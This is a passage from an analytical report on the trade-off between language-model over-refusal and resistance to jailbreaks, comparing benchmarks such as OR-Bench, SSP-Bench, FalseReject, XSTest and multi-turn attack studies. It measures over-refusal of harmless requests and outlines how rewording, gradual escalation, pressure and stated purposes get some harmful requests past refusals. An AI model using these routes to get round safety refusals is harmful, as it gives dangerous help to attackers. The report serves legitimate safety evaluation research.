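Moving the threshold left trades one error for the other, because the model answers fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones. Moving the humps further apart reduces both errors. If each hump is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between their centres is

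separation = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Here are three invented models:

| | Ordinary model | More cautious model | More discriminating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Threshold, measured from the centre of the harmless hump | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
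| Over-refusal rate | 16% | 31% | 7% |
| ASR, direct requests | 16% | 7% | 7% |
| ASR, disguise lowers the score by 1 | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| ASR, disguise makes harmful requests look harmless | 84% | 69% | 93% |

The cautious model resists every kind of attack better than the ordinary one, but it refuses twice as many harmless requests. The discriminating model does as well as the cautious one against direct requests and mild disguises, while refusing far fewer harmless requests. But it does worst of the three against a perfect disguise, because a model that can't tell an attack from a harmless request refuses both equally often.

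Both improvements help less when an attacker can try repeatedly. They more than halve the ASR for one try at a direct request, but over ten independent tries they would reduce it by only about two-fifths, from 82% for the ordinary model to 50% for the other two.

This picture also predicts that, across many models, those that refuse more harmless requests will answer fewer harmful ones if the models differ mainly in their thresholds, but will answer more of them if the models differ mainly in separation. If they differ in both, the two patterns can cancel out, so a correlation near zero wouldn't show that making a particular model more cautious is useless.

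Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, looked for such a boundary inside real models. They recorded each model's internal activity at the end of a prompt, reduced it to two dimensions and plotted the result. Harmful prompts, harmless prompts and harmless prompts of a kind models often refuse formed separate clusters. The last group often lay near the border between the other two. Pan and colleagues argue that over-refusals and successful attacks are both errors at this border.

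If the clusters are real, the models hold more information about which requests are harmful than their refusals reflect, and better training could use it. But the often-refused prompts came from a different collection than the others, so some of the clustering may come from differences in how the collections were written. The plots also included no disguised attacks, so they are better evidence about over-refusal than about robustness.

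### The trade-off among models of 2023 and 2024

The standard evidence for a safety margin comes from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts that should be safe to answer but might still trigger a refusal. A typical borderline prompt is a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to watch for.

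Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. If they judged a prompt harmful, a model without safety moderation answered it, and the prompt could still be included if the voters judged the answer safe. The voters accepted 16% of the prompts that experts labeled harmful, and Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the final prompts are harmful. The full collection has 80,000 prompts, and a harder set of about 1,000 contains only prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. A separate set contains 600 harmful prompts.

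Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts in the hard set (rank correlation 0.89). Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of these harmless prompts and Llama 2 70B refused 96.0%, while Mistral Large refused 9.7%. The Mistral models also answered about 20 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the Claude models. Most of these models therefore seem to have differed mainly in their thresholds for refusing.

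The hard set inflates the rates because it contains only prompts that had already caused several refusals. Claude 2.1's rate on the full collection was 73%. The harmful prompts were also direct requests, so the 0.89 figure concerns refusal rates and does not measure resistance to attacks.

Cui and colleagues also changed how readily individual models refused, which gives stronger evidence than comparing models from different developers. They added a system prompt telling four models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate then rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and about 55 on harmless ones. Mistral Large struck a much better balance, with rises of about 20 points on harmful prompts and only about 10 on harmless ones. Most of the jailbreak defences they tried on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B also increased both kinds of refusal.

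Changes between releases fit both hypotheses. The last GPT-3.5 Turbo release refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, down from 57.4% for the first, but it refused only 62% of the harmful ones, which looks like a higher threshold for refusal. The GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless prompts and were much safer, so OpenAI must also have improved how well its models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

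### Newer models give two different answers

In their May 2026 audit of open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032 across 21 models) between over-refusal and harmful compliance on OR-Bench. They conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about how vulnerable it is.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
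| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, a model developed for Hindi, is clear evidence that over-refusal can come from difficulty telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused two-fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful help on more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B made each error less than 1% of the time, so a low rate of harmful compliance doesn't require frequent over-refusal, at least for direct requests.

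The general conclusion is weaker than the correlation of −0.032 suggests, because that figure depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without Airavata, the correlation is about −0.40. The rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, is about −0.31 even with Airavata included. Both suggest a modest trade-off, but with about 20 models, neither is statistically significant at the 5% level.

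Which models over-refuse also depends on the test. Airavata's over-refusal rate was 40.70% on OR-Bench, 50.04% on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, and only 1.56% on XSTest. Teuken 7B's rates on the same three tests were 4.62%, 32.28% and 11.11%. On ToxiGen, the rate rose from 6.62% for Llama 2 7B to 17.08% for Llama 3 8B, then fell to 8.61% for Llama 3.1 8B, although Al Hasan and Biswas describe refusal behaviour as stable within model families. The Qwen models they tested stayed between about 2.6% and 3.4%.

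In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found a strong trade-off using newly generated prompts. They based the harmful prompts on documented AI incidents and existing collections, and changed the wording or framing of about half. For the harmless prompts, a model used Wikipedia articles to write questions close to the safety boundary. Two people checked a sample of 200, and both labelled 198 harmless. The final benchmark favours prompts on which models disagree, so the differences between models are larger than they would be in ordinary use.

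The table below shows eight of the 24 models. The last column is calculated from the two rates using the separation formula, with every safe reply to a harmful prompt counted as a refusal.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Over-refusal rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 12.7% | 3.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 32.2% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 16.1% | 3.4 |
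| gpt-oss-20b | 97.1% | 21.8% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.9% | 7.2% | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 3.9% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.7% | 1.3% | 2.3 |

Deniz and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.836 between safety and over-refusal, but the scores they print for all 24 models give about 0.77. Counting the five Qwen 3.5 models as one, since they behave almost identically, lowers it to about 0.67. The correlation is still strong, and because many of the harmful prompts were disguised, it suggests that cautious models resist mildly adversarial single prompts better.

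But models that are about equally safe can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts, and vice versa. GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-20b were about equally safe, yet gpt-oss-20b refused three times as many harmless prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o refused similarly few harmless prompts, but GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 32% of the harmful ones and Haiku to 7%. A buyer who treated over-refusal as a sign of safety would wrongly choose gpt-oss-20b over GPT-5 mini and see almost no difference between Haiku and GPT-4o.

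The safety rates need caution because Deniz and colleagues print a second set, attributed to the same judge, that does not match the first. GPT-4o's rate is 68.0% in one set and 42.0% in the other, and Gemma-3-27B's is 85.5% in one and 13.5% in the other. The trade-off still holds with the second set, which gives a rank correlation of about 0.78 for the 19 models that have all the necessary scores. Smaller comparisons may not hold. Separation improves from 2.9 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with the first set, but only from 3.0 to 3.1 with the second.

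The audit and SSP-Bench may disagree partly because they tested different models. In the audit, separation ranges from about 1.4 for Airavata to more than 5 for the Qwen 2.5 models, a much wider range than in the table above. When models differ that much in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, differences in threshold are harder to see. The correlation between over-refusal and safety therefore depends on which models a study includes, and neither figure can be generalized to all language models.

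### Does the order survive new prompts?

Deniz and colleagues generated their benchmark three times from scratch. Between versions, about 93% of model pairs kept their order on over-refusal and about 97% kept it on safety. The rankings are therefore quite stable when testers use the same method to produce new prompts.

Over-refusal rankings are less stable when the method changes. When models were ranked on an existing leaderboard of fixed tests and on the new prompts, 82.1% of model pairs kept their order, and the average model moved 2.65 places. In a group of 20 models, GPT-4o went from refusing the third-fewest harmless prompts to the tenth-fewest, while Gemma 4 26B moved from twelfth to fifth. Results on OR-Bench agreed fairly well with the new ranking (ρ = 0.779), but those on XSTest did not (ρ = −0.246).

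On safety, the leaderboard's overall ranking had almost no correlation with the new one (ρ = −0.044). Deniz and colleagues attribute this to the leaderboard's mix of tests. Seven measured whether models refused harmful prompts or answered them safely, and two measured whether the replies contained toxic language. Using only the first seven raised the correlation to 0.851, so the low overall correlation came mostly from averaging different measurements, not from models behaving unpredictably on new prompts.

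### Reducing over-refusal without making attacks easier

Comparing existing models can't show what would happen if a developer made one of them less cautious. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer by training models to refuse fewer harmless requests and then attacking them.

They produced about 16,000 harmless questions that look harmful. One model wrote each question, and another judged whether it was really unsafe. They kept a question only if at least one of four test models refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. The training answers first distinguish the question's safe and unsafe meanings, then help with the safe one and explain the concern about the unsafe one.

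Zhang and colleagues trained several small models on general conversations alone, and matching versions on a mix in which about a tenth of the examples came from FalseReject. Adding the FalseReject examples cut the share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused from 46.7% to 22.5% on OR-Bench's hard set, and from 34.5% to 0.8% on FalseReject's own test. The FalseReject test favours models trained this way because the same process produced the training and test questions. On four sets of direct harmful requests, the share of safe replies stayed the same or rose slightly.

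They then ran single-prompt attacks on 200 harmful requests. These are the ASRs without and with the FalseReject examples:

| Type of attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 51.5% → 45.5% | 46.5% → 46.0% | No result |
| Start of the reply written by the attacker | 33.5% → 27.5% | 40.0% → 31.5% | 49.0% → 48.5% |
| Automatic rewriting, version 1 | 79.0% → 75.5% | 87.5% → 86.5% | 84.0% → 79.5% |
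| Automatic rewriting, version 2 | 87.0% → 84.5% | 91.0% → 90.0% | 86.0% → 79.0% |

The ASR fell in all 11 comparisons, but each drop was less than about nine points, and with 200 requests a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The results are better evidence that the training didn't reduce robustness than that it improved it. They still count against the idea that a model must give up robustness whenever it refuses fewer harmless requests, because the ASRs should have gone up if training had only raised the threshold for refusing.

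It is less clear that the models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For both kinds of prompt, Zhang and colleagues count a reply as a success if it helps with the safe part of the request and avoids the harmful part. A model that answered everything this way would score 100% on both without distinguishing between them. That might be good behaviour, and it resembles the safe completions that OpenAI rewards in training, but it is a third option that a threshold between answering and refusing leaves out.

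Models trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning improved much more. Llama 3 8B trained on general reasoning examples refused under 2% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts but replied safely to only 32.9% of the harmful requests in Sorry-Bench. With the FalseReject examples, it refused none of the harmless prompts and replied safely to 97.8% of the harmful ones. Because the first version had almost no safety margin to lose, this result shows how much targeted training can improve a permissive model but doesn't tell us how much safety a cautious model would lose if it refused less.

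All these models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and none of the attacks was a conversation. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a persistent user could get more out of a model trained to give partial answers than out of one that refuses outright. This might happen because each partial answer gives the user something to build on.

### Putting the three scores side by side

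Testing whether cautious models better resist multi-turn attacks requires three scores for each model: single-turn refusal, over-refusal and multi-turn ASR. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm come close to providing all three, but they cover only one model. None of the multi-model comparisons in this report combines all three. OR-Bench, the audit and SSP-Bench use single prompts, while Cisco's studies and *MUSE* compare single prompts with conversations but don't compare over-refusal.

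Some models appear in more than one study, so the table below combines single-turn scores from SSP-Bench with multi-turn ASRs from Cisco and *MUSE* (Wang et al.).

| Model | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Over-refusal rate | Multi-turn ASR | Source of multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 93.8% | 3.7% | 25.86% | Cisco, open-weight |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.1% | 21.8% | 39.66% | Cisco, open-weight |
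| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 10.8% | 54.20% | Cisco, open-weight |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.7% | 1.3% | 87.02% | Cisco, open-weight |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% | 13.53% | Cisco, closed |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.8% | 0.6% | 43.47% with reasoning, 88.30% without | Cisco, closed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 0.0% | 27% escalation, 9% pressure | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 3.9% | 28% escalation, 27% pressure | Wang and colleagues |

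Multi-turn attack success rates can be compared only within the same study, because the studies used different attackers, goals and counting methods. That leaves one group of four models and two pairs, far too few to estimate how over-refusal relates to robustness in conversation. Among the four open-weight models, multi-turn resistance has a rank correlation of 0.4 with over-refusal and 0.8 with single-turn safety. Chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.4 more than a third of the time, and of at least 0.8 about a sixth of the time.

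Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 Fast refused very few harmless prompts and did badly in conversation, as the safety-margin hypothesis predicts. But Phi-4 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts as Gemma-3-1B and had twice its multi-turn ASR, although Gemma's limited ability may partly explain its result. GPT-4o also refused more harmless prompts than Gemini 3 Flash, yet it was no harder to attack by gradual escalation and three times as easy to attack under pressure. A higher over-refusal rate therefore doesn't guarantee better resistance in conversation.

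The rates in the over-refusal column also depend on the prompts used. Llama 3.3 70B refused 1.3% of the harmless prompts in SSP-Bench, 0.26% of those in the audit's OR-Bench test and 31.51% of those in FalseReject's test. Only the last rate would suggest a cautious model. The studies also ran at different times, and SSP-Bench does not specify whether Grok's reasoning was on.

Over-refusal tests also measure caution earlier in a conversation than the point where many multi-turn attacks succeed. In *MUSE*, successful gradual-escalation attacks took an average of 5.8 to 7.0 turns, depending on the model, to first get full compliance. A model could be very cautious about an opening message and much less so by the sixth. A more informative test would give the same model versions harmful and harmless conversations of the same length, on the same subjects, and measure how often they answer harmful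 requests and refuse harmless ones at each turn. If a model answered more of both kinds of request as the conversation continued, its threshold for refusing would have risen. If it answered more harmful requests but still refused as many harmless ones, it would have become worse at telling them apart.

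## Is cautious refusal a reaction to surface wording?

A model that recognised harmful requests mainly by their alarming words would refuse harmless questions and miss well-disguised attacks. The strictest version of this idea, the keyword hypothesis, predicts that models will refuse harmless requests containing words such as "kill" or "bomb" but answer the same requests once those words are removed. It also predicts that explaining a request's purpose will not prevent a refusal, because the words are still there, and that models will answer harmful requests written in mild language.

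If all of this were true, a high refusal rate on direct requests would be weak evidence of robustness in conversation, where a patient user can avoid stating the harm openly.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

XSTest uses contrast pairs, which match harmless prompts with similarly worded unsafe ones, to test whether models react to surface wording. In one harmless prompt, the user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. An unsafe counterpart keeps the verb but makes a person its object. A model has to take the object into account to answer the first prompt and refuse the second, since it would refuse both if it reacted only to "kill" and answer both if it never refused.

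The XSTest paper attributed false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning models had become too sensitive to certain words and phrases. The evidence for this was good for models of that time. Llama 2 refused 14% of the harmless prompts even without its usual system prompt, according to Bocconi University.

Newer models rarely make this mistake. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none refused more than 2.8%. The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the harmless questions in FalseReject, so they still over-refuse prompts that look suspicious because of more than one ambiguous word. Developers may also have trained their models to pass XSTest, which has been public since 2023.

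Classifiers account for some of the remaining over-refusals. On OR-Bench's hard set, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusals therefore came from the classifier and provide no evidence about how the model interprets a request.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, wrote a broader test called XSB, with 340 harmless and 240 unsafe prompts of 12 types. They graded the replies by hand. Counting partial refusals, DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the harmless prompts, Llama 3.3 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21.1% and Qwen2-VL 27.4%. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but that doesn't fit its own breakdown by prompt type.)

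That breakdown is hard to reconcile with the keyword hypothesis. All four models answered every request for a definition or basic fact about a dangerous subject, including one about the chemical composition of sarin gas. Yet Qwen2-VL refused 48% of questions about historical events such as massacres, and DeepSeek-Coder refused 64% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. "Sarin" is surely a more alarming term than "social security number", so a model reacting to keywords should have been more likely to refuse the sarin question. The exact rates are uncertain because each of these types has only 25 harmless prompts.

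### Taking the alarming words out

Yuan and colleagues wrote XSB and marked the words in each prompt that they expected to cause a refusal. They then used three methods to estimate how much each word contributed to refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. The first, SHAP, estimates a word's average effect across many combinations of the other words. The second masks one word at a time, and the third tracks how the output changes as the input moves from a neutral baseline to the real prompt. SHAP matched the marked words best, with an accuracy of 0.82.

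This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The marked words usually name the subject of the request, so they would also strongly affect a model that responded to the meaning of the whole sentence.

Changing the prompts is a better test. Yuan and colleagues either told the model to ignore the marked words or had another model rephrase the request without changing its intent. The table shows the share of prompts that four older Llama models did not fully answer:

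| Model | Harmless, original | Harmless, told to ignore words | Harmless, rephrased | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.0% | 4.6% | 2.1% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 13.2% | 7.9% | 2.5% | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.6% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

Rephrasing removed between 65% and 85% of the refusals of harmless prompts, as the keyword hypothesis predicts, though some of that drop may have come from clearer questions rather than the removal of keywords. Telling the model to ignore the keywords helped much less, but this isn't evidence against the hypothesis, because the keywords were still in the prompt.

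Rephrasing the unsafe prompts removed only 5% to 9% of refusals. If alarming words had been the main reason for refusing these prompts too, milder wording should have removed many more. But some harmful requests may be impossible to rephrase mildly without changing what they ask for. These models also answered many of the original unsafe prompts, so the ones they refused may have been the most blatant.

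Rewording a request can defeat a refusal, as the pair of pyrotechnics prompts sent to OpenAI's o3 showed. But attackers often have to search for a disguise that works, while the keyword hypothesis implies that leaving out the obvious words should usually be enough. A proper test would be to write each harmful request in both alarming and mild language, have people confirm that both versions ask for the same thing, and send both to current models.

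The marked words do seem to contribute to correct refusals. Yuan and colleagues also reduced the models' internal attention to them, which raised compliance with unsafe prompts by 3 to 15.5 percentage points. A developer who made a model insensitive to such words would probably lose some useful refusals along with the mistaken ones.

### How training can create a trigger

A harmful request usually contains plenty of harmless language. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, might begin with "Can you help me" and mention creating a video. Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these parts refusal triggers. Their definition goes beyond keywords to include ordinary actions and ways of asking for help.

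To isolate the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request, removing the harm and keeping everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had lost most of its refusals, using the objective

α × (error on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on answering harmless requests)

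where a higher α puts more weight on learning to refuse. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the rewritten, harmless requests. With α at 0.2, it refused 71.4% of them. When GPT-4o rewrote them again more loosely, dropping some of the original details, the rate fell to 45.4%.

The model refused all the rewritten requests when α was 1, but that is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. The fall from 71.4% to 45.4% is better evidence, and it suggests that refusal spreads most to harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones used in training.

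If that's right, the harmless examples in training should resemble the harmful ones too. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples with just 248 based on the rewritten requests. These are results for the Llama 3 model:

| Test | Before safety training | General harmless examples | Matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, general requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
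| Over-refusal, school mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard set | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| ASR, Sorry-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| ASR, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly raised the attack success rate. Xue and colleagues write that over-refusal fell below its level before safety training, but for this model it remained above that level on all five of their tests. The harmful prompts were direct requests, so the results don't show what would happen in conversation.

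The model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which is also a reason to be cautious about the experiment. No plausible list of dangerous words would cover those problems, so this training probably made the model refuse almost indiscriminately, which commercial models don't do. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for set phrases. In Jordan's tests, a search of this kind gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges. An error that large would not explain the difference on mathematics, but it could matter for the smaller differences.

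Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the effect of individual words more directly. Replies in safety training data often open with a stock apology and refusal, then give a reason. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones, varying the safety replies. The model answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the replies contained both the stock sentence and the reason, and 71% when they contained only the reason. The average attack success rate on four sets of harmful and adversarial prompts barely changed, from 21% with both to 20% with only the reason.

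They then chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained a separate model for each, adding the stock refusal only to replies to the roughly 51 harmful requests containing that word. Each model answered fewer harmless questions containing its word than any of the other four did. The average gap was about 11 points. If the choice of word made no difference, this would happen for all five words only about once in 3,000 times.

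This is the clearest evidence that training can turn a word into a surface trigger, though the trigger makes refusal more likely, not automatic. Every model except the "money" one still answered more than half of the harmless questions containing its word. Repeating a stock sentence seems to cause some of the unnecessary refusals, even when the sentence isn't itself a refusal. When every safety reply opened with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

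### The same words in different tasks

If individual words decided whether a model refused, what the user wanted done with the text shouldn't matter much. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* by putting ordinary, sensitive and harmful texts inside different tasks. For example, a model might have to translate a dangerous question or judge its sentiment, neither of which requires answering it.

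| Task | Harmless prompts | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 36.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 47 | 27.7% |
| Identifying keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling the words | 186 | 0.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate was 36.7% on one task and 0.5% on another. The tasks had different numbers of prompts, so they did not all use the same set of texts. This may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. Llama-3.1-8B also isn't typical of all models. In XSB, no model refused more than 5.7% of a similar type of prompt, which included requests to translate a sentence about making a bomb.

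Maskey and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the model's internal activity. For each task, they calculated the average difference between refused and answered prompts to get a refusal direction like the one in *ALTSTEER*. A single direction captured 79.7% of the differences for correct refusals of harmful requests, but only 46.9% for over-refusals. In this model, correct refusals have much more in common across tasks than over-refusals do.

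The contrast was much weaker in two other models: 78.9% versus 74.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 73.5% versus 67.3% for Gemma-3-4B. So it's too early to say that the two kinds of refusal generally work differently inside a model.

Maskey and colleagues also tried to suppress over-refusal in Llama. Removing the general refusal direction cut over-refusals from 55% to 25% but also cut correct refusals from 65% to 20%. Adjusting the model separately for each task eliminated over-refusals in their sample, but correct refusals still fell to 30%. The two kinds of refusal must therefore overlap considerably, even in the model where they look most distinct.

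This fits Xue and colleagues' broad definition of a trigger better than it fits the keyword hypothesis. An instruction to translate is also surface wording, and a model could learn to refuse when it appears with a sensitive sentence. But the trigger would be the combination of task and subject, which a list of forbidden words could not describe.

### Explaining a harmless purpose

Conversation makes it possible to test whether a model's responses change. Yuan and colleagues' second benchmark, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios, such as a language lesson or a magical world, with 20 prompts in each. Nearly all the prompts are harmless only within their scenario. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of the prompts in the first five turns and 56% over all 20, or about 51% from the sixth turn on. Qwen2-VL fully answered 27% over all 20 turns.

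In these figures, models seem to become more suspicious as a harmless conversation continues, but some of the later refusals may have been reasonable because the test provided the scenario only at the first turn. After that, the model saw only the new prompt and up to four of its own previous replies. A request to translate a question about buying weapons looks much less innocent when the model can no longer see that it is part of a language lesson.

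*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better test. It pairs each of 398 harmful-looking requests with a harmless purpose. For example, one user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that it's for a marketing course. Simulated users pursued these requests with 14 models in 5,970 conversations. In some, the user explained the purpose or asked again with that purpose in mind. In others, the user only complained, reworded the request without adding context, or said things like "I see".

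For each request, Zheng and colleagues wrote a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose, and measured how many the model supplied:

| Model | First reply | Purpose given at the start | Conversation without explanation | Conversation with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 42.8% | 65.4% |
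| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 31.4% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% |

Across all 14 models, conversations with an explanation covered 17 to 37 points more of the checklist than those without one, with an average difference of about 25 points. This is strong evidence against the prediction that explaining the purpose makes no difference. But the difference probably overstates how much refusal itself changed, because the explanation also gives the model information about what the user wants to know. For example, a first reply can't cover a marketing student's needs if the user hasn't mentioned a marketing course.

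Replies to users who explained their purpose covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than the model's average reply, while replies to users who complained or reworded the request without context covered 7.1 points less. Unfortunately, Zheng and colleagues combined complaints with rewording, so this result doesn't separately test the keyword hypothesis's prediction that rewording alone should sometimes work. They also found that models supplied even less after a user said "I see" or paused to think. They interpret this as greater caution, but a simpler explanation is that the user hadn't asked for anything.

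The explanations also led to more harmful replies. For every model, the share of conversations containing a harmful reply was higher than the share of harmful first replies, rising from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some increase was likely anyway, because a conversation has more replies for the judge to check. But that can't fully explain the large difference between these two models, and Haiku's result shows that a model can respond to an explanation without becoming much less safe.

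Zheng and colleagues conclude that a first refusal is a poor guide to safety over the conversation. Conversations that began with an outright refusal ended with about the same average harmfulness as the others. Across the 14 models, however, their figures give a rank correlation (ρ) of about 0.64 between harmful first replies and harmful conversations, close to the value for Cisco's open-weight models. Part of this correlation is automatic, because any conversation with a harmful first reply counts as harmful. Still, a model's record on first replies seems to partly indicate its record in conversation, even if a single refusal does little to predict what comes later.

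### The same question after a larger request

Jordan's main experiment kept the wording of the final request the same and changed only what came before it. The experiment is based on the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone asks for a large favour, expects a refusal, and then asks for a smaller one. Studies have found that people are somewhat more likely to agree to the smaller request after refusing the larger one.

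The smaller requests were 60 questions asking for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The larger version asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. For comparison, Jordan also asked the smaller question on its own and after a harmless factual question on the same subject. The table shows how often each model gave the opinion:

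| Model | Asked alone | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
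| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The larger request made four Claude models answer much more often, but it made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer less often. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved similarly when asked the question alone, but after the larger request Opus 5 answered about two-thirds of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did.

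Opus 5 refused the larger request outright in only 57.5% of trials, and in many others it had already supplied much of the ranking. That doesn't explain the whole effect, since the gain was still 33.7 points when Jordan counted only the outright refusals.

Wording alone can't explain these results, because the final question never changed. The questions also contain no violent or criminal language, yet most of the models declined most of them. Jordan suggests that models tend to keep their answers consistent with what they have just refused, so a refusal to make an objective ranking may not extend to a modest opinion. The experiment didn't test this explanation, which also doesn't account for why the models react in opposite ways.

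Extra turns can also make a model more cautious. A harmless opening question lowered compliance for all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. That may not apply to other subjects, because a harmless opening had little effect on compliance with requests from public benchmarks, or slightly raised it. The door-in-the-face technique did not significantly raise compliance with the benchmark requests on any of the six models tested, so it doesn't look like a promising attack.

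### Which refusals are shallow?

Jordan also took 265 refusals of borderline requests from the benchmarks, meaning requests the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered when Jordan repeated them. All of the requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan had each request rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same subject instead. The models then answered 263 of the 265 every time, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference.

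Whether the models refuse therefore seems to depend a good deal on what the user will receive, as well as on the subject. Jordan didn't test reworded requests that still asked for something usable, so the new wording may account for some of the improvement. A model that distinguishes between explaining a subject and supplying a tool is judging requests more sensibly than the keyword hypothesis predicts.

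The prediction about removing alarming words holds up best of the four, but mainly for harmless requests and in small, older models. Current models seldom refuse a harmless request because of one ambiguous word, and explaining the purpose of a request often helps. Mild wording gets some harmful requests through, but rephrasing had little effect on most refusals of unsafe prompts. It is therefore fair to call many borderline refusals "shallow", but not refusals in general.

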